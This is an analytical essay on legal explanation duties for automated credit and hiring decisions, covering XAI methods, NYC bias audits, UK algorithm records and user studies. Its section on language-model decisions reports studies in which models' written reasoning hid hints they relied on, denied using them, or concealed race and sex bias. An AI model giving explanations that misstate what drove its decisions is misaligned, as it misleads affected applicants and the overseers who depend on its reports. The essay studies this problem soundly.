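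American administrative law has a rule against this, set out in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), where the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. Górski's comparison with judges is weaker here because a bank that writes one letter at a time doesn't face the same checks. A judge's reasons are open to appeal and shape how similar cases are decided, so a judge who treated the neighbour differently would have to say why.

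A language model could draft the justification from the case file and the output of XAI tools. Górski recognizes that the draft might be convincing but false, and so proposes supporting the model with logical rules written by experts. That design still depends on knowing what the scoring model did. Justification therefore cannot replace explanation in automated decisions, although it can require more than explanation does. The bank's letter would have to state that the applicant was refused the loan because of the short time at the address, and why the law allows a lender to count that. If the bank can't give a legal reason, it should remove time at the address from the formula.

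## Whether current methods can produce the explanations the law asks for

The bank can truthfully write that a short time at the address led to a refusal only if it knows that it did. Any employee can check this if the bank uses the four-number formula. With boosted trees, the bank depends on tools such as LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search, and researchers disagree about whether these tools can meet the legal standard.

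Those who think current methods can produce the explanations the law asks for often point to counterfactuals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended them in 2017, partly because they could help people contest decisions. A controller can generate them with little effort and without exposing the model's internal workings, and they're easy to understand. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites psychological research suggesting that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how past events could have gone differently. Sovrano and colleagues think that attributions can help too, and rank SHAP first among ten methods for the AI Act.

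On the other side, Górski warns of a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but nothing substantial changes. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Other critics object on technical grounds that an explanation may misrepresent the model, change from one run to the next, or be accurate but useless to someone trying to show that the decision was wrong.

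### Turning the legal standard into tests

The Court of Justice's ruling on the Austrian phone contract sets the most detailed standard. It requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" that a person can understand and use to challenge the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article on recent research, the Court took "meaningful" information to be "useful, relevant, important and easily understandable". The bank could test for these four properties.

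| Property | What the law asks for | A test the bank could run |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The procedure and principles actually applied | Change an input that the explanation calls decisive, run the model again and see if the result changes as described |
| Intelligible | Concise information in plain language | Ask people without training to say which data counted against the applicant |
| Specific to the person | Which of this person's data the controller used, and how | Compare the letters of two people whom the model refused for different reasons |
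| Useful for a challenge | Enough understanding to contest the decision | Put known errors into test files and count how many readers find them |

Faithfulness implies stability, although the ruling does not mention it. If, for the same file and model, a tool ranks missed payments first on Monday and the address first on Tuesday, the bank can't present both as the main reason for the refusal.

Several researchers have compared legal requirements for explanations with technical ones, including Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) in *How should an explanation be?* Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) covered data protection, product safety, liability and fiduciary duties in an earlier comparison, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They concluded that each field of law needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods did not fully provide them, falling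 short mainly on correctness and on estimates of how much confidence an explanation deserves.

A 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, *Explainable AI for the EU right to explanation*, found that the literature meant to connect law and XAI mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles. Hummel and colleagues observe that most XAI research focuses on technical metrics rather than regulatory compliance, which may be part of the reason. A method may still comply with the law, but this gap means that a bank can't rely on published research to show that its own method does.

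### A ranking of ten methods

Sovrano and colleagues tried to fill this gap by scoring individual methods against individual articles of the AI Act. They started from 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 algorithms and chose ten widely used methods that work with any model. Each method received a score from 1 to 5 on each of seven properties, which they grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one.

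A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name all the inputs that influenced the result and no others, stay stable under small changes, and be short. It must also partly resist manipulation, but it need not cover the model's full rationale.

A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The scores are divided by 5 and averaged within each group using these weights, and the overall result is the plain average of the three groups. SHAP received 5 for both faithfulness properties, 4 for both robustness properties and 3 for brevity, so its score for Article 86 is

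(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

The same formula gives these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same result for similar people, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules. SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76).

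Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking of methods did not change. They did not vary the scores, and SHAP's lead depends on its two top scores of 5 for faithfulness. If both were 3, SHAP would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would overtake it. Those two scores are open to dispute because SHAP's ranking of the inputs can change with the baseline, and a letter that gives only that ranking leaves out the choice of baseline.

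The researchers suggest that readers can treat a score as a percentage of regulatory alignment. That seems too generous, because they also say that scores only have meaning relative to the other methods in the set. SHAP could score highest of the ten methods and still fall short of what a court would demand. The framework also has no score for how well an explanation helps somebody challenge a decision.

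### What legal experts thought of the explanations

Lawyers will often be the first people to judge a company's explanation, so State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed several types of explanation to academics and professionals who work on AI and law. In the invented case they used, a bank decided a credit application automatically. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive examples, which show similar applicants who got a different result. The team received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

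The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legality were mixed, and the team could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The more an explanation allowed people to exercise their rights, the more compliant it seemed to the experts.

XAI tools can't supply all the information a lawyer would look for. State and colleagues cite guidance from EU data protection regulators recommending that controllers tell people which categories of data they use and why they consider those categories relevant. SHAP can calculate that a short time at an address lowered an applicant's score by 0.8. It can't show why the bank considers the address relevant, so someone at the bank has to write that part.

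Nine hand-picked experts can't represent the legal profession. They also answered before the Court of Justice suggested counterfactuals in its February 2025 ruling, and they might now view contrastive examples more favorably. But the same ruling makes their complaint about clarity more serious. If specialists in AI law struggle with a chart of SHAP values, most loan applicants will too.

### Disagreement between methods

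*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2022 by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, compared popular explanation methods and found that they often gave different explanations for the same output. Practitioners had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and relied on rules of thumb. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in the same year that post-hoc explanations fail when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. A bank that wants to avoid a dispute, for example, could choose whichever method gives the explanation least likely to provoke one. According to research surveyed in Popoola and Sheppard's *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), people can also deliberately make explanation tools misleading.

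Later work showed that some of the disagreement between tools is harmless. Tessa Han and colleagues found that many local methods can be understood as simple approximations of the model, so two tools may differ because they approximate it in different ways. But SHAP alone can also give different explanations for the same prediction, which Hyunseung Hwang and colleagues called explanation multiplicity in a 2026 paper.

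In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, last revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues argue that the problem comes from asking for a local explanation of a model that may be arbitrarily complicated, rather than from badly designed algorithms.

An applicant may know only what kind of model the bank uses and that it refused them. Many possible models fit those facts. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the model could treat other applicants in a random sample. They proved that SHAP and Anchors are not informative for decision trees of unlimited size, and that counterfactuals and explanations based on a model's slopes are not informative for smooth functions without further limits. All these methods become informative once the applicant knows that the model is simple enough, for example because its trees have only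 a few levels.

The counterfactual "With an income of €48,000 you would have got the loan" illustrates the problem. With the original formula, €49,000 would also be enough, because every extra euro raises the score. A large tree model could approve the applicant at €48,000 and refuse them at €49,000, perhaps because of a branch it learned from a few unusual customers. An applicant who got a raise to €49,000 and was refused again would feel deceived, although the bank's statement was true.

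Collecting more explanations doesn't solve this. Günther and colleagues showed that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can match all of them and still behave differently everywhere else.

These are worst-case results for tabular data, and a model trained on real loans will usually be less erratic than the proofs allow, but the applicant cannot know this. The bank can provide some assurance by constraining its trees during training so that more income never lowers a score, an option in common software, and by saying so in the letter. The counterfactual then holds for every income above €48,000. The NeurIPS abstract *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* (2026), for a talk that co-author Ulrike von Luxburg is due to give in December, similarly proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to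 explanations.

### Explaining a decision and showing that it was wrong

Even an informative explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König examine why. They distinguish contestability, the ability to challenge a decision as wrong, from *recourse*, which means helping people change their circumstances so that they get a better result next time. Recourse assumes that the original decision was right.

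A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it sets a minimum probability of repayment and uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability from the facts on file. A refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standard because the model underestimates that probability, the file contains an error, or the bank never collected a fact that would have changed the decision.

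Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations can reveal only that there is an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's. Suppose a bank refuses someone with an income of €47,900 and tells them that €48,000 would have been enough. If two such similar applicants deserve the same answer, as most people would say, the bank is wrong about one of them. But its mistake may be that it would approve the applicant with €48,000.

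LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which sounds absurd. If LIME's approximation is close enough, this shows that some of the model's estimates for similar applicants are wrong. But a wrong estimate can still fall on the correct side of the approval threshold. All of this assumes that the applicant's intuition is right, and intuitions about lending are often wrong.

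They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

**Equally good models disagree.** Suppose the bank trains 100 models that perform equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start the training, and that 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever decision is correct on the available facts, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. The argument depends on accurate data, and the bank can answer it by giving a good reason for preferring the model it used.

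The applicant whose file wrongly includes a namesake's missed payments needs to see the recorded data and find out what the model would do with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. Here, entering zero missed payments would turn the refusal into an approval.

An explanation of a model covers only the inputs the model has, so it cannot show that the bank overlooked something decisive. If the model has no input for savings, for example, no explanation of it would mention that an applicant had enough savings to repay the whole loan.

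*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, reaches a similar conclusion. They consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and also want people to be able to test a limited number of their own. A bank that offers a counterfactual assumes the applicant's file is correct. It may advise the applicant to clear a missed payment and wait another year, when the payment is actually a stranger's and should be removed from the file.

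The German critique is convincing about what explanations can prove, but the law requires an explanation to help the applicant challenge the decision, not to prove the applicant's case. A letter that mentions two missed payments does this if it prompts the applicant to check the payment records, even though it isn't evidence of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that EU law already gives people rights to some of the stronger evidence. If they are right, a controller that sends only a SHAP chart may be withholding the more useful part of what it must provide.

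### Decisions made with language models

Unlike boosted trees, a language model can write the letter itself. If the bank gives it an application file and asks for a decision with reasons, it will write about the applicant's income and payments. The result looks intelligible and specific to the person, but it is much harder to know whether it is faithful, meaning whether the stated reasons are the ones that drove the decision.

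*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning disclosed its use 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be faithful.

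A loan file can contain such hints too. If a clerk once noted that a customer "seemed unreliable", a model might rely on that note and then write an explanation that mentions only income.

Asking a model to explain itself may not produce an accurate explanation. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (January 2026), William Walden found that models denied relying on hints they had demonstrably used. Anthropic found a more innocent inaccuracy when it studied a model's internal steps. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school, but internally it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

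The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks are closer to the decisions the law covers. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of their bias by race or sex, so a rejected applicant given that reasoning as an explanation would have read about qualifications and experience.

Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for contradictory answers that the models defended with plausible arguments. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing. This helps little with loan decisions, because a foreign-sounding name can sway a model without the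 model writing anything down.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The studies still show that a bank needs to test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful.

A different approach is to identify the passages in a document that influenced a model's prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies such techniques to models that predict outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights, and the experts disagreed with the results. The techniques may not be at fault, because if a model relies on legally irrelevant passages, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a lawyer.

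The most dependable test is the one that exposed the bias in hiring. The bank can change the name, the address or the clerk's note in a file, run the model again and see if the decision changes. It needs to repeat this many times because a language model may give different answers to the same file. The test can show that a fact mattered only if somebody thought to change it.

### Which duties a bank can meet today

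How far a bank can comply depends on the duty and on the kind of model that makes the decision.

| Duty | Interpretable model | Complex model on tabular data | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the system's role (Article 86) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the specific principal reasons (US credit law) | Yes, once the bank has chosen a comparison | Usually, if it tests the reasons against the model | Not reliably |
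| Explain the procedure actually applied to this person (GDPR) | Yes | Partly, with tested counterfactuals and stated limits on the model's behaviour | Not reliably |
| Explain the logic of a credit assessment (Consumer Credit Directive) | Yes | In general terms, with the same limits for individual results | Not reliably |
| Let deployers interpret the output (Article 13, from December 2027) | Yes | Probably, if the provider tests its explanations on users | Doubtful for consequential decisions |

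The entries for Article 86 cover only the system's role. If staff simply adopt a language model's recommendation, explaining the main elements of the decision is as hard as meeting the GDPR duty.

"Partly" is the hardest entry to judge, because no court has yet said how faithful an explanation of a complex model must be. A counterfactual that the bank has checked against the model is true, specific and easy to read. It would probably satisfy many courts if the bank also listed the data used and said which way each important item can move the score. A SHAP ranking alone is more open to challenge, because it omits the baseline and many readers won't understand it.

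Technical difficulty is a poor defence for a bank that can't explain its model. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) attributes to Selbst and Powles the view that the GDPR bars controllers from deploying systems they can't explain. The Court of Justice has not gone that far, but SmarterArticles notes that the right to an explanation applies even when the processing is highly complex.

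A bank that wants to use a language model can reduce the problem by using it only to extract figures, such as income and the number of missed payments, from the applicant's bank statements. The formula could then calculate the score. Nobody could explain exactly how the model extracted the figures, but the letter could list them, and the applicant is well placed to spot errors, such as missed payments that belong to someone else.

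## Whether disclosures and explanations are made and used

Listing those figures protects the applicant only if the bank sends the letter, the applicant notices the stranger's missed payments, and the bank then corrects the file. Any of these steps can fail. An organisation may ignore its duty to disclose or explain. It may comply by producing a document that nobody can find or understand. Or people may understand the information and still get nothing changed. Better enforcement solves only the first problem. The second requires rewriting the document, and the third requires somebody with the power to correct the mistake.

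### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. They must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates that the software will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

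The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a group is at a disadvantage, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

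In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. They also checked the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

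The researchers could not show that any employer had broken the law, despite the many missing audits and notices. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without an audit on its website may be hiding one, may use no such software, or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply. Employers may also send the notices to applicants by email, so a notice missing from a website doesn't prove a violation either.

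The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of these said the law did not apply to them.

A December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller came closer to showing actual breaches. It examined New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' disclosures and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. The department also depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

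The audit is better evidence that duties were neglected than the students' count, because the auditors compared documents with the rules instead of inferring a breach from a lack of disclosure. It still doesn't show how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when their study appeared in June 2025.

The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The city also has trouble tracking its own software. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a further review by the comptroller found the city still relying on its agencies to report the AI tools they use.

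### Published audits that candidates could not use

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They knew of no central public collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding anything. Only 31% of the documents the students took for audits were audits. Many of the others were privacy notices, diversity statements or reports on pay.

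According to *Null Compliance*, none of the employers' reports explained enough to help candidates who found them decide whether to apply. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so candidates often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company they were applying to. Some auditors used invented data, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the candidates' scores.

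Missing data made even genuine figures hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose another 50 women had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the actual ratio would be 0.53 if the software had rejected all 50 (selecting 40 of 150 women), and 1.2 if it had selected them all.

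Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption about the missing applicants, and 28% could have been if those applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everybody else.

Local Law 144 also does little to correct a bad audit result, even when a reader understands it. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and the law allowed the employers to keep using the software. Candidates cannot sue under the law. They can ask to be assessed another way, but the employer does not have to agree unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

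Publishing a bad ratio can still hurt the employer, because federal regulators and rejected candidates may use it as evidence in a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Such decisions may explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell collection were below 0.8.

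Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. One company told the Cornell researchers that it still used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helps candidates, since no law requires employers to publish the selection rates of the recruiters who replace the tools.

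### Records of British government algorithms

The UK's recording standard avoids some of New York's difficulties, because departments fill in a common template and publish it on one central site. For several years, however, they hardly used it. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. So about six existed in the spring of 2024, two and a half years after the government launched the standard. Yet the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reported that 32 of the 87 public bodies surveyed in autumn 2023 were already using AI. Many of their tools were probably outside the standard's scope, but it is very unlikely that only six were covered.

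The number of published records rose quickly once the rule was mandatory and officials began helping departments to comply. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by that March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, written in 2026, gives a total of 125 records. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a private compilation, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

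On the government's own measure, departments have therefore reached 100%. But departments drew up the list of tools themselves, and it leaves out anything they adopted or discovered after March 2025. It also leaves out arm's-length bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems, and the minister referred to the recording standard in reply (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The government thus appears to have no separate list to check the records against, so the share of missing systems is unknown, as it is in New York. The growth from six records to 125 still shows that a duty without penalties can get documents published if officials pursue it.

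In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how the records affect public understanding and trust, but its progress page gives no results.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a much less favourable view of the general position in its September 2026 report. Witnesses had described software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) names two threats to the right to an effective remedy: too little transparency about how AI contributes to decisions, and a lack of effective ways to challenge those decisions.

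The committee wants a statutory duty on anyone who deploys a system with significant effects, including private companies, which the recording standard doesn't cover. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which deployers would have to state when they use AI and "provide a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This is algorithmic transparency, despite the word "explanation". A worker flagged by the software would learn that the employer uses it to detect misconduct, but not why it flagged them. For individual decisions, the committee would instead strengthen the data protection rules, and it insists that a human's mere presence is not meaningful involvement.

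The inquiry drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Such evidence shows that people have gone without a remedy, but it can't show how often.

### What AI developers disclose by choice

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of foundation models, also called general-purpose models, on their openness. Scores are out of 100 and based on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses what it pays data labelers. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average across ten developers in October 2023 was 37. For the next edition, the researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and the average rose to 58, largely because companies released information that had not been public before.

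The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports an average score of 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens to a model after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

The averages before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored 13 companies, some for the first time. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points under the new criteria. Drops as large as Meta's and Mistral's probably also reflect some real reduction in disclosure, but the averages alone can't show how much.

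No law required most of what the index measures, so these scores are not evidence that developers ignored a legal duty. Article 53 of the AI Act had applied for only four months when the 2025 edition appeared, and California's SB 53 was not yet in force. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency. This supports the case for legal duties, because a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when its priorities change. New York's experience suggests that legislators should also specify the format of disclosures.

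### What people receive when they ask for the logic

Someone who wants to know the logic of a decision usually has to ask the organisation that made it, and several groups of researchers have done so. The largest of these studies, described by Clive Norris and colleagues in *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017), predates the GDPR. It covered 184 requests to public and private organisations in ten European countries, made under the 1995 directive, which already gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions. In 71% of cases, the organisation either did not address automated decision-making or did so in a way that fell short of the law. In 43%, the researchers did not obtain their personal data.

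Some of the caution that applies to New York's missing audits also applies to the 71% figure. An organisation that makes no automated decisions has no logic to explain, and an applicant who gets no explanation can't tell whether the organisation has none to give or is evading the request.

Insurance offers a better test because insurers routinely calculate premiums by formula. For *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020), Jacob Dexe, Jonas Ledendal and Ulrik Franke had customers ask seven companies, which together held 90% to 95% of the Swedish market, how they set the price of home insurance. The answers varied widely. Some listed the relevant factors, some gave examples and some described the logic. At least three answers probably arrived too late to comply with the GDPR.

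Dexe and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 insurers in five countries and again found shortcomings and omissions (*Explaining Automated Decision-Making*, 2022). They thought translation might be partly responsible. The English GDPR requires "meaningful" information about the logic, the Dutch text "useful" information and the Polish text "important" information, so companies in different countries could in good faith read the duty differently. The Court of Justice has since combined these meanings in its ruling on the Austrian phone contract.

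A customer might learn from a list of factors that a building's age affects the premium, but not whether the insurer has the right age for their house or how much that age added to their bill. They would therefore have little to dispute. Under the 2025 ruling, a bare list would probably be inadequate for an automated decision because it doesn't describe how the company used this customer's data. All these studies predate that ruling, and companies may answer better now.

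People can learn more from weak answers by comparing them. In *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access* (2018), René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten worked with a group of people who sent more than a hundred access requests. Non-compliance was widespread, and participants did not find the replies effective for learning what organisations did with their data. However, comparing replies to similar requests gave them a standard for judging which organisations were withholding information.

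The evidence on the right to explanation therefore shows that some organisations ignore their duties and others give answers people cannot use. Unusable answers seem to have been the more common problem among the Swedish insurers, whose customers got replies that often would not have helped them find a mistake.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can be prompt, true and readable without improving anyone's judgement. Most experiments on this question test people who work with a model, such as doctors or inspectors, rather than people it is used to assess, so they are mainly evidence about explainability.

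*Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Julian Senoner and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest results in favour of explanations. Factory workers looked for faulty electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. All of them saw a model's prediction for each image, and some also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. The heat maps made the factory workers 7.7 percentage points better at the task and the radiologists 4.7 points better.

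Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) reported a less encouraging result in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Advice from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

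| Experiment | Participants | Model | Gain from adding explanations, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Factory workers, 9,600 assessments | Mostly accurate | 7.7 |
| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists, 5,650 assessments | Mostly accurate | 4.7 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Sound | About 1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The same clinicians | Deliberately biased | 2.3, not statistically significant |

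The biased models are the harder test, since one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation is to catch a faulty model. The heat maps highlighted parts of the image with no bearing on the diagnosis, but most clinicians apparently did not recognise this as a warning.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, suggests why the results differ. In its five studies, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People were less likely to accept its answers blindly when an explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking remained laborious, they tended to accept the answer anyway. A factory worker can look at a spot highlighted by an AI on a circuit board and see whether anything is broken, but a doctor shown a highlighted area on an X-ray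 still has to work out what it means.

When people can't easily check an explanation, it may just make the model more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had about 1,600 people judge reviews and answer law-school entrance test questions with a model's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Nannini notes that researchers in the legal literature on the AI Act also warn that explanations could increase automation bias. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), by Max Schemmer and colleagues, found that across earlier experiments, adding explanations to a model's predictions had no overall effect on people's performance.

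Fewer experiments involve the people a decision affects. French law requires sellers of life insurance to explain why a policy suits a particular client, so Astrid Bertrand, James Eagan and Winston Maxwell tested such explanations on ordinary users of an automated adviser. *Questioning the Ability of Feature-Based Explanations to Empower Non-Experts in Robo-Advised Financial Decision-Making* (2023) reports that the explanations improved neither users' understanding nor their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Conversational explanations did increase trust, including among people who had not understood them. This supports the concern of Wasserman Rozen and colleagues that a fluent letter could persuade someone to drop a good claim.

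In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to judge the fairness of a decision on a loan application. Participants thought the lender had informed them more fairly when it explained its decision, and thought the procedure was fairer when they could contest the result. Human oversight made no detectable difference. The study measured perceived fairness, and a lender could score well on that while wrongly refusing loans.

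The clearest failure of explainability in the experiments is that people see an explanation but can't use it to detect a mistake. The successes suggest that explanations should cover things the reader can check. For example, a refused applicant can't assess a SHAP value of −1.2 but knows whether they missed two payments.

### From information to a correction

The best evidence that ordinary people can use information to correct errors comes from American credit reports. In a 2012 report to Congress, the FTC described a study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their files at the three national credit bureaus with a researcher's help. Of these, 26% found at least one potentially important error. Of the 262 people who filed a dispute, 206 got at least one report changed, and 129 saw a credit score change as a result. About one participant in twenty saw a change large enough that they might have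 qualified for a cheaper loan.

The FTC later went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still believed their reports contained errors. Even so, the success rate is far higher than any in the studies of New York's audits or European access requests. American consumers could read the entries and knew whether they were true, and the law requires the bureau to investigate disputes. A candidate in New York who finds an impact ratio of 0.6 can't check it, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to act on it.

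The participants also had help that most consumers do not get, so the study shows what disputes can achieve but not how many people would start one alone. They were disputing factual errors, and the same procedure could help an applicant who has a namesake's missed payments on file. It could not help a tenant who lost points for a recent move, because the bureau would find that the address was correct.

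## Trade secrets and who holds the information

A tenant who wants to dispute the points a loan formula assigns for a recent move needs either the formula or data on many customers. The bank may reply that both are trade secrets. EU law defines a *trade secret* as information that people in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. The loan formula in the bank's safe probably qualifies.

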